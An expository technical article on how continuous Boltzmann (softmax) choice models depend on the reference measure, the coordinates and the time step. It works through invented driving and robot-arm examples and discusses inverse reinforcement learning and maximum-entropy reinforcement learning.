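# How continuous Boltzmann choice models depend on parameterization, reference measure and time step

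## How a softmax over a continuous space depends on a reference measure

A Boltzmann choice model describes how someone picks one option out of several. Each option has a reward, a number for how much the chooser values it, and the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax or noisy rationality. The constant β, the rationality coefficient, controls how much reward affects the choice. At β = 0 reward has no effect, and as β grows the chooser picks the best option more reliably. Some authors use the temperature λ = 1/β instead.

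Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers often do this by assuming that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, then solving for the reward function (and sometimes the β) that would make their behaviour likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls Boltzmann rationality the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. It lists uses well beyond goal-directed action, including modelling people's stated comparisons between options and the sentences they produce.

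Making choice probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward) fully specifies them for a finite list of options, but a continuum of options, such as driving speeds, steering angles or arm paths, also requires a reference measure. This measure determines which sets of options count as equally large before reward is considered. Two analysts who choose different reference measures can infer different preferences from the same data.

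### Luce's rule for finite menus

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the rule behind the model in 1959. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, state it for finite menus. Write p(a, A) for the probability of choosing a from the menu A. Luce's choice axiom requires

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

for every smaller menu B that contains a. Choosing tea from the whole menu has the same probability as landing somewhere among the hot drinks and then choosing tea from those alone. An equivalent condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds of tea against coffee stay the same whatever else the café sells. Luce proved that, if every option has some chance against every other, the axiom holds exactly when there is a function v with

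p(a, A) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)), summing over all b in A.

The choice probabilities pin v down up to an added constant.

The exponential in this theorem is only notation, since any positive weight is the exponential of something. Getting exp(β × reward) requires a further assumption about how the odds depend on reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, assumes that the odds of a against b are an increasing function ψ of the difference in their values. With three options, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. Hence ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y), and the only increasing functions with that property are ψ(x) = exp(βx) for positive β. With only two options, this constraint doesn't arise and other formulas would also work. No axiom fixes β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices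 reveal only the product of β and reward, and a claim about someone's β is meaningful only for a given scale of reward.

On a finite menu of n options, a softmax with β = 0 gives each option probability 1/n, counting every item once. This equal weighting can mislead, most plainly when the menu lists near-copies of one thing as separate items, and modellers sometimes replace it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add a bias α(a) to the reward in the exponent, so that a chooser with no time to deliberate picks a with probability proportional to exp(α(a)). Pitis describes a version with a base policy π₀, in which probabilities are proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of a. A modeller who does neither still has a fully specified model on a finite menu, but not over a continuum.

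### From a sum to an integral

A sum of positive terms over every speed between 5 and 35 metres per second is infinite, and in a smooth model no single speed has positive probability anyway; only ranges of speeds do. An integral has to take the place of the sum. An integral needs a measure, meaning a rule that gives every set of options a size. With m for that measure, the model becomes

p(da) = exp(βR(a)) m(da) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(βR(a)) m(da).

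Here da stands for a tiny set of options around a, R(a) is the reward, and Z is the normalizer, which makes the probabilities add to one. If m has a finite total, setting β = 0 leaves p proportional to m. The reference measure is therefore an assumption about how someone would choose if every option were equally good.

Pitis expects the axiomatic argument to extend to this setting, with ratios of densities relative to m in place of odds, but calls the choice of m "an additional modeling input", which the axioms do not supply. This choice varies between papers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) defines its continuous-action model against an explicit measure of finite total size. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) uses a fixed probability measure that gives some weight to every region of the action space. Pitis notes that Soft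 Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses Lebesgue measure (ordinary length, area or volume) in its chosen action coordinates.

The usual derivation of the finite logit does not settle which reference measure to use, because it does not carry over to a continuous space. It adds independent random noise from the lopsided, bell-like Gumbel distribution to the utility of each option, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Peeters, den Boer and Mandjes (2020), in *Continuous Assortment Optimization with Logit Choice Probabilities under Incomplete Information*, study a seller who offers a continuous range of products, and they replace the logit's sums with integrals over length. They point out that the derivation would then need the maximum of uncountably many random variables. They leave open whether another account of noisy utility could justify the integral.

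Multiplying m by a constant usually leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the same constant multiplies Z. It does change the log-sum value, (1/β) log Z, which is the value a softmax chooser assigns to a whole set of options. Under counting measure, the log-sum value can exceed the value of the best single option by as much as (log n)/β, a bound that Pitis gives. Under a probability measure, it can never exceed the value of the best option. The constant also affects choice probabilities when the options include both a continuum and a stand-alone option. Peeters and colleagues give "buy nothing" a weight of 1 and give a set of products the integral of a preference function over that set. Suppose the products are loans of any length up to one year and the preference function equals 1 throughout. If length is measured in years, the integral is 1 and the probability of taking a loan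 is 1/(1 + 1), or a half. If length is measured in months and the preference function is kept at 1, the integral is 12 and the probability is 12/13, about 92 per cent.

### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose one analyst describes options by a number a, and a colleague describes the same options by b = g(a), where g is smooth and one-to-one. Both write "density proportional to exp(β × reward)", and each treats their own coordinate as flat, so that equal lengths get equal weight. The colleague's measure gives a tiny interval the size db, and db = |g′(a)| da. In the first analyst's coordinate, the colleague's model is

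p(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)) ρ(a), with ρ(a) = |g′(a)|.

This ρ is the Jacobian factor, the local stretching of length. In several dimensions it is the local stretching of volume, the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Because ρ = exp(log ρ), the factor can move into the exponent:

exp(βR(a)) ρ(a) = exp(β [R(a) + (1/β) log ρ(a)]).

The colleague's model with reward R is the same as the first analyst's model with reward R + (1/β) log ρ. If the reward function can take any shape, no amount of choice data from this one set of options can distinguish the two descriptions.

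An invented example, with no source behind it, gives a feel for the size of the effect. A driver has reward R(v) = −(v − 20)²/50 for a speed of v metres per second, β is 1, and speeds run from 5 to 35. If speed is the flat coordinate, the density of speeds is a bell curve with its peak at 20. Now let the flat coordinate be s = 1/v, the number of seconds per metre. Then |ds/dv| = 1/v², and the density of speeds is proportional to exp(−(v − 20)²/50)/v². The logarithm of that is −(v − 20)²/50 − 2 log v, with slope −(v − 20)/25 − 2/v. Setting the slope to zero and multiplying by −25v gives

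v² − 20v + 50 = 0, so v = 10 + √50 ≈ 17.1.

The other root, 2.9, is a minimum and lies outside the range. (The lower limit on speed does real work here. Without it the seconds per metre run to infinity, while the reward of standing still is only −8, and Z is infinite.)

Inference errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the observed speeds form the bell curve around 20 metres per second. An analyst who assumes a reference measure uniform in speed infers a preferred speed of 20. One who assumes a measure uniform in seconds per metre has to cancel the factor 1/v², and so infers the reward −(v − 20)²/50 + 2 log v. Its peak solves v² − 20v − 50 = 0, which gives 10 + √150, or about 22.2 metres per second. A car driven at the inferred optimum would go about 8 kilometres per hour faster under the second analysis, even though both analyses use the same records.

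The position of a density's peak depends on the coordinate used for plotting, so the example may only show that the peak is a bad summary statistic. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) addresses this problem for densities over a neural network's weights by writing the density relative to an explicit base measure and transforming both together. The Jacobian factors then cancel, and the peak does not move. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) defines a most probable value that is invariant in the same way. For the driver, this method puts the peak back at 20 under either model, but only if the analyst already knows which measure to divide by. The two models also give different probabilities for the same event, whichever coordinate is used for plotting. The probability of driving slower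 than 20 is one half if the reference measure is flat in speed. If it is flat in seconds per metre, the probability is the integral of exp(−(v − 20)²/50)/v² from 5 to 20 divided by the same integral from 5 to 35, or about 71 per cent.

Kristiadi and colleagues also show that any metric (a rule for measuring distance, and hence volume) gives invariant answers if one transforms it properly, so requiring invariance does not determine which metric to use.

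### When β is large, and when β is the thing to infer

The added term (1/β) log ρ shrinks as β grows. For the driver with a general β, the peak under flat seconds per metre solves v² − 20v + 50/β = 0, which gives v = 10 + √(100 − 50/β), or 19.7 at β = 10 and 19.97 at β = 100. The share of choices below 20 falls more slowly, from 71 per cent at β = 1 to about 56 per cent at β = 10 and 52 per cent at β = 100, because the spread of the choices narrows only in proportion to 1/√β. Below β = 1/2 the equation has no real root, and the density decreases with speed across the whole permitted range.

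A theorem in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* shows that, in a sequential problem where the controller guards against errors in its model of the world, the softmax solution converges to the ordinary maximizing one as the temperature goes to zero, provided the optimal values vary continuously enough with the action. The details of the reference measure don't affect this limit because the measure gives every region some weight. The choice of m therefore matters little when modelling near-perfect choosers, but human behaviour is usually interesting to model because it is not near-perfect. With many dimensions, the temperature may also have to be lower before m stops mattering, because log ρ is a sum with one term per coordinate when a map transforms each coordinate separately.

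Maximizing expected reward plus (1/β) times entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, also yields the softmax, and the space in which entropy is measured serves as the flat coordinate. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in controllers trained to make a simulated leg with 80 muscles walk, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each muscle, the controller draws an unbounded number u and squashes it into an activation a = (tanh u + 1)/2 between 0 and 1. A flat density in u becomes a density of 1/(2a(1 − a)) in a, which piles up at both limits. Measuring entropy on the activations instead adds the average log Jacobian, log(2a(1 − a)), to the objective, which pulls the controller's average action inward.

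The three versions of the controller differed only in the entropy term. With the entropy of u, 71.42 per cent of muscle commands ended up within 5 per cent of a limit, compared with 29.76 per cent with no entropy term and 18.83 per cent with the entropy of the activations, over three training runs each. This order matches the prediction from the Jacobian factor, and the gaps are large. But the experiment is an imperfect test of the softmax formula, because these controllers can only represent Gaussian distributions over u. In a second task, simple penalties on the average action moved it inward just as well.

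The coefficient β is more sensitive to the reference measure than the optimum is. In another invented example, someone's choices a are spread evenly over (0, 1], and the analyst takes the reward to be log a. Since exp(β log a) = a^β, the model's density is proportional to a^β times the Jacobian factor, and the analyst needs the β that makes this product constant.

| Flat coordinate | Jacobian factor ρ(a) | Density proportional to | β that fits even choices |
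|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | a^β | 0 |
| log a | 1/a | a^(β − 1) | 1 |
| a² | 2a | a^(β + 1) | −1 |

Depending on which coordinate is treated as flat, the model describes the same person as indifferent to reward, noisily pursuing it, or tending to avoid it. More generally, a flat coordinate a^k yields β = 1 − k for any nonzero k, so an analyst who is free to choose the coordinate can get almost any β. Changing the coordinate shifts β by a fixed amount, so the choice matters little when β is large. If the data gave β = 100 with a as the flat coordinate, the other two rows would give 101 and 99.

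### Why a fine grid does not help

One might try to avoid the dependence on a reference measure by dividing the continuum into small cells and applying Luce's rule to them. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) takes this approach to the closely related problem of finding the most probable parameter value. It acknowledges that the answer changes with the parameterization, but treats this as a subtle issue that disappears in applications once one discretizes the parameter space "meaningfully".

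When a continuous choice model is derived as a limit of finite ones, the spacing of the finite options determines the reference measure. Peeters and colleagues derive their model this way. They place n products at the points i/(n + 1), each with weight v(i/(n + 1))/(n + 1), and as n grows, the sums in the logit become integrals over ordinary length because the products are evenly spaced along the line. If the products are instead evenly spaced in b = g(a), the number in a small interval around a is proportional to ρ(a), and the limit contains exp(βR(a)) ρ(a), as in the colleague's model from before.

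On a grid of the driver's speeds with equal steps from 5 to 35 metres per second, half the points lie below 20. On a grid with equal steps of seconds per metre, the range runs from 1/35 to 1/5, and speeds below 20 metres per second lie between 1/20 and 1/5. Their share of the points is (0.2 − 0.05)/(0.2 − 0.0286), or 87.5 per cent. Going from thousands of points to millions doesn't change either share, and at β = 0 these shares are also the choice probabilities.

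Sometimes the grid points are the actual options. If a cruise control moves in steps of one kilometre per hour, the driver chooses among those settings, and counting them is at least a defensible start. This justification doesn't apply to a grid that the analyst chooses for numerical convenience.

### Jaynes's invariant measure

The physicist Edwin Jaynes met the same gap in probability theory. His subject was the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions that fit what one knows, pick the one with the largest entropy. For finitely many possibilities entropy is −Σ p log p, and the principle gives a definite answer. The obvious continuous version, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, changes with the coordinate. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objects that nobody had derived that expression in the first place. Starting from discrete points and letting them fill the line, Jaynes obtains

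H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the limiting density of the points. Under a change of coordinates p and m pick up the same Jacobian factor, which cancels in the ratio, so H is invariant. Maximizing H subject to known averages yields m(x) times an exponential, divided by a normalizer. That is the Boltzmann choice model with its reference measure in view.

Jaynes acknowledges that this moves the problem to the choice of measure: "The conclusions, evidently, will depend on which measure we adopt." He proposes using symmetry to choose it. Suppose two observers know nothing about the rate r of a random process, and their watches run at different speeds. They are in the same state of knowledge, so they should assign r the same form of distribution, and only a density proportional to 1/r keeps its form when the clock changes.

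Applied to the driver, that rule would make the logarithm of speed the flat coordinate. This has the advantage of treating speed and seconds per metre alike, since log(1/v) = −log v. The peak then solves v² − 20v + 25 = 0, at about 18.7 metres per second, between the two earlier answers. But Jaynes's m describes what an investigator knows, while the m of a choice model describes what an indifferent driver does, and a driver on a real road has a good idea of the scale of speeds. The symmetry argument therefore supports 18.7 only if there is some reason to think that indifferent behaviour has the same symmetry.

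It might be possible to determine m more empirically. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, choices depend less and less on reward as the deadline tightens, until only the bias term matters in the limit, so an experimenter could separate bias from reward by varying the deadline. Their result is for finite menus, but the bias term plays the same role there as m does here.

### Coordinates, measure and time step

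It is easy to run together three modelling decisions that the cases from robotics, transport and economics involve. The choice of coordinates is harmless by itself. An analyst who states m, and transforms it along with everything else, gets the same probabilities and the same β in speed as in seconds per metre. Coordinates do damage when someone writes a density without naming a measure, because "flat" then means flat in whatever units the data happened to arrive in. (They can also slip in through the reward. A reward that is linear in speed is not linear in seconds per metre, but that is an assumption about preferences, and one can argue about it as such.)

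The choice of reference measure is a substantive assumption in any coordinates. A change in the measure can be offset by a change in the reward. This trade-off matters when the analyst restricts the reward to a simple family, as in the log a example, or applies the inferred reward in a setting with different options.

The modeller also chooses the time step h, the interval between two successive modelled choices. A softmax model of a driver who picks one speed for a whole trip uses the reference measure once, on a line of possible speeds, whereas a model of a driver who picks a speed every second uses it again at each step. Halving h doubles the number of random choices per minute, even if the coordinates, the measure and β stay the same.

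## Recovering a reward from continuous actions

The driver in the earlier example chose one speed for a whole trip, but most records of behaviour come from people who act repeatedly. Each action changes the situation they face next. A driver who speeds up now, for example, will be closer to the car in front a second later. An analyst therefore has to separate the reward of an action from the value of the situation it leads to, and the reference measure affects both.

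*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), a convenient example because its treatment of continuous actions makes the reference measure explicit.

### The soft Bellman equation

At each step a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ whose distribution depends on s and a. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, with γ below 1. Taking β = 1 and writing m for the reference measure, the model is

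Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a],

V(s) = log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)) m(da).

Q(s, a) is the value of an action, including what it leads to, and V(s) is the log-sum value of everything available in state s. Together these lines are the soft Bellman equation. (The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q where this one has the log-sum.) The density of the person's actions relative to m is

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

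So m affects today's choice through p and how much the person values future states through V, which contains an integral against m.

The continuous version of GenPQR requires m to have a finite total, which rules out ordinary length on the whole line. It also requires the density p to be positive everywhere, with a bounded logarithm. The paper supports this version with a proof, but its experiments all use finite sets of actions. In the experiments with 40 actions, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward stayed below 0.5, while the error of DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single well-observed action, rose above 4.

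### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

An analyst can estimate the log density of actions, ℓ(s, a) = log p(a | s), from data. One reward that explains the data perfectly is r = ℓ. With this reward, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation, because exp(ℓ) is a density that integrates to 1, and the log of 1 is 0. Every state then has the same value, so the person gains nothing by looking ahead.

Many other rewards fit equally well. Pick any bounded function c(s) of the state and set

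r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s, a].

The reward r̃ adds c(s) to the original reward and subtracts the discounted c(s′), a change called potential-based shaping. Adding c(s) to both Q(s, a) and V(s) then solves the soft Bellman equation for r̃. The behaviour stays the same because p depends only on Q − V. Over a whole path, the added and subtracted c terms cancel in pairs, leaving only c at the starting state.

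To pick one reward out of this family, GenPQR uses a normalization. The analyst chooses a distribution ν over actions, possibly a different one for each state, and fixes the average reward under ν. Economists often fix the reward of one "do nothing" action at zero, as John Rust did in a 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. An analyst could also set the average over all actions to zero, or take the average from separate data on outcomes. With the average set to zero, the method finds the one bounded solution of

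W(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + γ E[∫ W(s′, a′) ν(da′ | s′) | s, a]

and returns the reward

r(s, a) = W(s, a) − ∫ W(s, a′) ν(da′ | s).

The first equation is linear. W is the value of taking a and then following ν forever, if the reward at every step is ℓ. This is why the method needs only a density estimate and some regressions. Unlike the discrete version, the continuous version can't use a single anchor action when single actions have measure zero, because ν must have a density relative to m.

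The paper proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward in the shaping family. In the loan picture, both policies start in the same state, so shaping adds the same c to each one's value. Someone who only wants to rank policies can therefore use ℓ as the reward without normalizing it. According to the paper, recovering the normalized reward matters for interpreting it, or for predicting behaviour under different dynamics or a different discount factor.

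### Changing the reference measure

All of this holds for one fixed m. The paper doesn't compare two reference measures, so the following derivation has no source behind it.

Suppose a second analyst uses m′(da) = ρ(a) m(da), where ρ doesn't depend on the state and has a bounded logarithm. The records are the same, so the probabilities are the same, and the density relative to m′ is p/ρ. The second analyst therefore starts from ℓ′ = ℓ − log ρ(a). Assume that both use the same ν, that ν doesn't depend on the state either, and write K for the average of log ρ under ν. Try the solution

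W′(s, a) = W(s, a) − log ρ(a) − k

for some constant k. Substituting it into the right-hand side of the linear equation gives

ℓ − log ρ(a) + γ E[∫ W dν] − γK − γk = W(s, a) − log ρ(a) − γ(K + k).

The two sides agree if k = γ(K + k), so k = γK/(1 − γ). Subtracting the average under ν removes k, and leaves

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log ρ(a) + K.

The recovered reward shifts by −log ρ(a) plus a constant. This shift does not depend on the discount factor or the dynamics. For the driver, changing the reference measure from uniform in speed to uniform in seconds per metre gives ρ(v) = 1/v², so the reward gains 2 log v, as it did for a single choice.

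It would be convenient if this shift were a case of shaping, because the theorem on value differences would then cover it. It never is, unless ρ is constant. To see this, suppose that some bounded c satisfied

c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s, a] = K − log ρ(a)

for every state and action. Hold a fixed. The right-hand side is then a constant, and the constant function c = (K − log ρ(a))/(1 − γ) solves the equation. Because γ is below 1, it is the only bounded solution. But c has to be the same function for every a, which forces log ρ(a) to be the same for every a.

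Changing the reference measure can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose that in every state the observed speeds are normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 5 metres per second. With speed as the flat coordinate, the recovered reward is −(v − 20)²/50 plus a constant. A policy that keeps very close to 20 then earns about 16/50 = 0.32 more per step than one that keeps very close to 24, or 3.2 more in total if γ = 0.9. With seconds per metre as the flat coordinate, the second policy gains 2 log(24/20) ≈ 0.365 per step relative to the first, which puts it ahead by about 0.045 per step, or 0.45 in total.

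The ranking does survive if the analyst scores policies in the same terms as the model of the person. Let π(a | s) be a policy's density relative to m, and score each step by r(s, a) − log π(a | s), so that a policy loses points for concentrating on a few actions. Under m′ the density becomes π/ρ, and the score of a step is

r − log ρ + K − log π + log ρ = r − log π + K.

Every policy gains the same K per step. On average, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference measure. *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) builds its control problem around this penalty and states the reference measure as part of the problem. The reversal in the driving example comes from dropping the penalty, which happens when someone infers a reward and then gives it to a planner that maximizes the reward alone.

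### Comparisons that survive

Some conclusions need no reference measure at all. Take two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a and b, and compute the double difference

[ℓ(s₁, a) − ℓ(s₁, b)] − [ℓ(s₂, a) − ℓ(s₂, b)].

The double difference measures how much more the person favours a over b in the first state than in the second. Changing the measure subtracts log ρ(a) − log ρ(b) from both brackets, so the double difference stays the same. V cancels within each bracket, so the double difference of ℓ equals that of Q. Shaping doesn't change it either, because shaping adds the same c(s) to every Q in a state.

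In an invented example, the density of speeds v is proportional to exp(−(v − 20)²/50) on dry roads and to exp(−(v − 16)²/50) in rain. The speeds to compare are 15 and 25 metres per second.

| Flat coordinate | Preference for 15 over 25 in rain | The same on dry roads | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Seconds per metre | 0.58 | −1.02 | 1.60 |

The analysts disagree about whether the driver likes 15 and 25 equally on a dry road. They agree that rain shifts the driver's preference towards the slower speed by 1.6 units, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by about five. The 1.6 is a difference in Q, so it includes whatever the driver expects to follow from each speed. It is a difference in immediate reward only if the choice of speed doesn't affect the next state.

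### When the measure varies with the state

The cancellation relied on ρ being the same in every state. If the factor is ρ(s, a), the double difference changes by

−[log ρ(s₁, a) − log ρ(s₁, b) − log ρ(s₂, a) + log ρ(s₂, b)].

This is zero for all states and actions only if log ρ is a function of the state plus a function of the action. The recovered reward changes too, by −log ρ(s, a) up to shaping. This is because ℓ is a valid reward under the first measure and ℓ − log ρ(s, a) is valid under the second, and under each measure all other valid rewards differ from that one by shaping.

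A robot or human arm is a physical example. One analyst might treat joint torques as the flat coordinates, and another the velocity of the hand. The map between the two depends on how the arm is bent. The calculation below is again unsourced, and uses the simplest arm that shows the effect. The arm moves in a horizontal plane and has two links of length 1, with a mass of 1 at the elbow and another at the hand. Let q be the angle at the elbow, with q = 0 for a straight arm.

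Over a short time step h, the torques change the joint velocities by h times the inverse of the arm's inertia matrix, whose rows are (3 + 2 cos q, 1 + cos q) and (1 + cos q, 1). Its determinant is

3 + 2 cos q − (1 + cos q)² = 2 − cos² q = 1 + sin² q,

so an area of torques becomes an area of joint velocities h²/(1 + sin² q) times as large. Next, joint velocities become hand velocities. Turning the shoulder moves the hand at right angles to the line from shoulder to hand, and turning the elbow moves it at right angles to the forearm. The parallelogram that these two movements span has area |sin q|. Multiplying the two factors gives

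ρ = h² |sin q| / (1 + sin² q).

With the elbow at a right angle, ρ is 0.5h², and at 10 degrees it is 0.169h². The logarithm of the ratio is 1.09, so, up to shaping, the analyst who treats hand velocity as flat infers 1.09 more units of reward per step at 10 degrees, relative to a right angle, than the other analyst does. A nearly straight arm can reach only a narrow set of hand velocities. A measure that is flat in hand velocity gives this set little weight, so V is low, and the analyst must add reward to explain why the person goes there. This extra reward grows without limit as the arm straightens completely, and the boundedness condition in GenPQR fails.

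Over a very short step, ρ depends only on the posture, so it cancels from the double difference for a fixed pair of torques. But an analyst who works with hand velocities will naturally compare a fixed pair of hand velocities, and the same hand velocity requires different torques in different postures. This analyst would therefore compute a different quantity from the same records than an analyst who works with torques.

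With larger movements the cancellation itself fails. Take the turn of the elbow, Δ, as the action, keep the shoulder turn the same throughout, and treat the position that the hand reaches as flat. Then ρ = |sin(q + Δ)|, which mixes state and action. For postures of 30 and 90 degrees and turns of −20 and +20 degrees, the change in the double difference is

−[log(sin 10° / sin 50°) − log(sin 70° / sin 110°)] ≈ 1.48,

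enough to multiply the inferred odds ratio by 4.4.

### Levine and Koltun's local approximation

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) presents an older method, whose test cases included robot arms with joint torques as actions. The standard approach at the time was to divide states and actions into a grid, which became unworkable as dimensions were added. In the paper's comparison, a grid-based method could not handle arms with more than two links.

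They treat the whole sequence of controls u as one option, with density

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ,

where r(u) is the total reward along the resulting path. The reference measure is ordinary volume in the controls, so for the arm it is flat in torque. The integral runs over every possible control sequence. (Later methods estimate such integrals by sampling.) Levine and Koltun instead use a Laplace approximation, which replaces r near the demonstration by a quadratic and integrates that exactly. With g for the gradient of r at the demonstration, H for its matrix of second derivatives, and d for the number of controls, the log-likelihood is

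L = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (d/2) log 2π.

(The paper prints this formula with H, but the line above it correctly has −H.) Near a peak, H is negative definite, so the first term penalizes any remaining slope at the demonstration. The second term favours rewards that fall away steeply on all sides. The best-fitting reward therefore puts the demonstration on a sharp local peak. That peak need not be the highest, so a driver who takes every corner well on an indirect route still provides usable data.

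The method looks only at the neighbourhood of the demonstration, which limits what a change of coordinates can do to it. Levine and Koltun don't examine this, but the chain rule is enough. Let the new coordinates be y, with u a smooth one-to-one function of y, and let B be the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to y. The new gradient and second derivatives are

g̃ = Bᵀg and H̃ = BᵀHB + C, where C = Σ gᵢ ∇²uᵢ,

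and ∇²uᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th control with respect to y. Suppose first that the demonstration is exactly locally optimal, so that g = 0. Then C vanishes, det(−H̃) = (det B)² det(−H), and

L̃ = L + log |det B|.

The extra term doesn't involve the reward, so if the demonstration is an exact local optimum under two candidate rewards, the method compares them the same way in either coordinate system. If the map from y to u is linear, the comparison is the same even without exact optimality, because C is zero and B cancels from gᵀH⁻¹g. Changing the units of torque, for example, doesn't affect the comparison.

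This invariance is a property of the approximation. The exact model with y as its flat coordinate integrates over all control sequences, including distant ones where the Jacobian factor differs, so its comparison of two rewards can change even when g = 0.

When the demonstration is slightly off the peak, C is no longer zero. It depends on g, which differs between candidate rewards, so the comparison between them changes. The driver example shows how severe this can be. The single observed speed is 20 metres per second, and the candidate rewards are −(v − 18)²/50 and −(v − 22)²/50. In terms of speed, g is −0.08 for the first and 0.08 for the second, and H is −0.04 for both. The likelihoods are equal, as expected from the symmetry.

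In seconds per metre, s = 1/v, so dv/ds = −v² and d²v/ds² = 2v³. The new gradient is −v²g, and the new second derivative is v⁴(H + 2g/v). Leaving out terms that are the same for both candidates,

L̃ = ½ g²/(H + 2g/v) + ½ log(−(H + 2g/v)).

The bracket H + 2g/v is −0.048 for the candidate at 18 and −0.032 for the one at 22. L̃ is then −1.585 for the first and −1.821 for the second, so the method now favours the candidate at 18 by 0.24.

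Under the exact model that is flat in seconds per metre, c = 22 has a higher likelihood than c = 18. Both candidates give the observed speed the same reward, so their likelihoods differ only through the normalizers. Integrating exp(−(v − c)²/50)/v² from 5 to 35 gives about 0.0511 for c = 18 and 0.0314 for c = 22, a log-likelihood difference of 0.49. The approximation moves in the wrong direction because, away from the peak, the third-order terms it drops are as large as the effect of the Jacobian factor.

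Human demonstrations are never exactly optimal, so they fall in this second case. Levine and Koltun learned rewards from sixteen 13-second recordings for each of three driving styles in a simulator, where the controls were gas, brakes and steering. The learned "aggressive" driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour against 158.2 for held-out human recordings, but the learned "tailgater" averaged 97.5 against 115.3. The results don't show whether the choice of controls contributed to that gap. There is some evidence that curvature terms can be small in practice. To save time, Levine and Koltun usually drop a term of the same form as C, which comes from the curvature of the dynamics, and report similar results when they keep it.

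### Entropy before and after squashing

Reinforcement learning runs the problem in the other direction. The experimenter knows the reward, chooses where the policy's entropy is measured, and sees what behaviour comes out. As with the simulated leg, many controllers draw an unbounded latent number x for each motor and squash it, here to a = tanh x, between −1 and 1. Measuring entropy on the executed actions instead of the latent numbers adds to it the average of

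j(x) = Σ log(1 − tanh² xᵢ),

with one term for each motor. At a = 0 the term is zero. At a = 0.99 it is log(1 − 0.9801) = log 0.0199 ≈ −3.92, so the density of actions is about 50 times the density of latent numbers.

In Soft Actor-Critic, the factor 1 − a² also multiplies any gradient that reaches x through the action, as *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) points out. At a = 0.99, this slows learning about fiftyfold. It doesn't shift the point where learning settles, because the factor scales every contribution that flows through the action. Training partly on the unscaled gradient does shift that point, biasing x towards whichever limit the value function's gradient currently points to.

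The term j(x) changes the objective. Its slope in x, −2 tanh x, produces the inward pull in the leg experiment. He and colleagues calculate that this pull is proportional to E[tanh x] for a Gaussian controller. A bonus on latent entropy does not directly shift the mean and only widens the spread. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares two squashing functions, tanh and the error function, erf. If the target density of actions is smooth and positive up to the limits, the matching latent density falls off exponentially under tanh and like a Gaussian under erf. This affects only how hard the latent density is to represent when entropy is measured on the actions. But when entropy is measured on the latent numbers, replacing tanh with erf changes the reference measure over actions, and therefore which behaviour is optimal.

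Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv tested the choice on diffusion policies in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). These policies start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps, eight in this case. One version included j(x) wherever entropy appears: in the policy's objective, the value estimates, and the rule that adjusts the temperature to hold entropy near a target. Another left it out of all three. A third used no tanh and instead drew numbers between 0 and 1 from Beta distributions and stretched them to the range of the motors. They ran each version with three entropy targets on five simulated control tasks with four random seeds, for a total of 180 training runs of 50 million interactions each.

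Measuring entropy before squashing worked best, with an average return of 584.9 at the loosest target and 583.7 at the tightest, compared with 564.2 and 561.4 for the Beta version at the corresponding settings. Sanokowski and colleagues describe the version with entropy measured after tanh as "substantially less robust" across its targets, particularly on a swimming fish and on a two-link pendulum with sparse rewards. They caution that the comparison changes the policy objective, the value estimates and the temperature rule together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the temperature rule. The ranges of targets also differed between the versions.

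The Beta version also measures entropy on the executed actions, because stretching the interval from 0 to 1 onto the interval from −1 to 1 adds only a constant to the entropy. It came within about 4 per cent of the best, which suggests that a flat measure over actions is not in itself a bad choice for control. The problem may be the combination of tanh with a correction that varies from sample to sample, though the Beta version differs in other ways as well.

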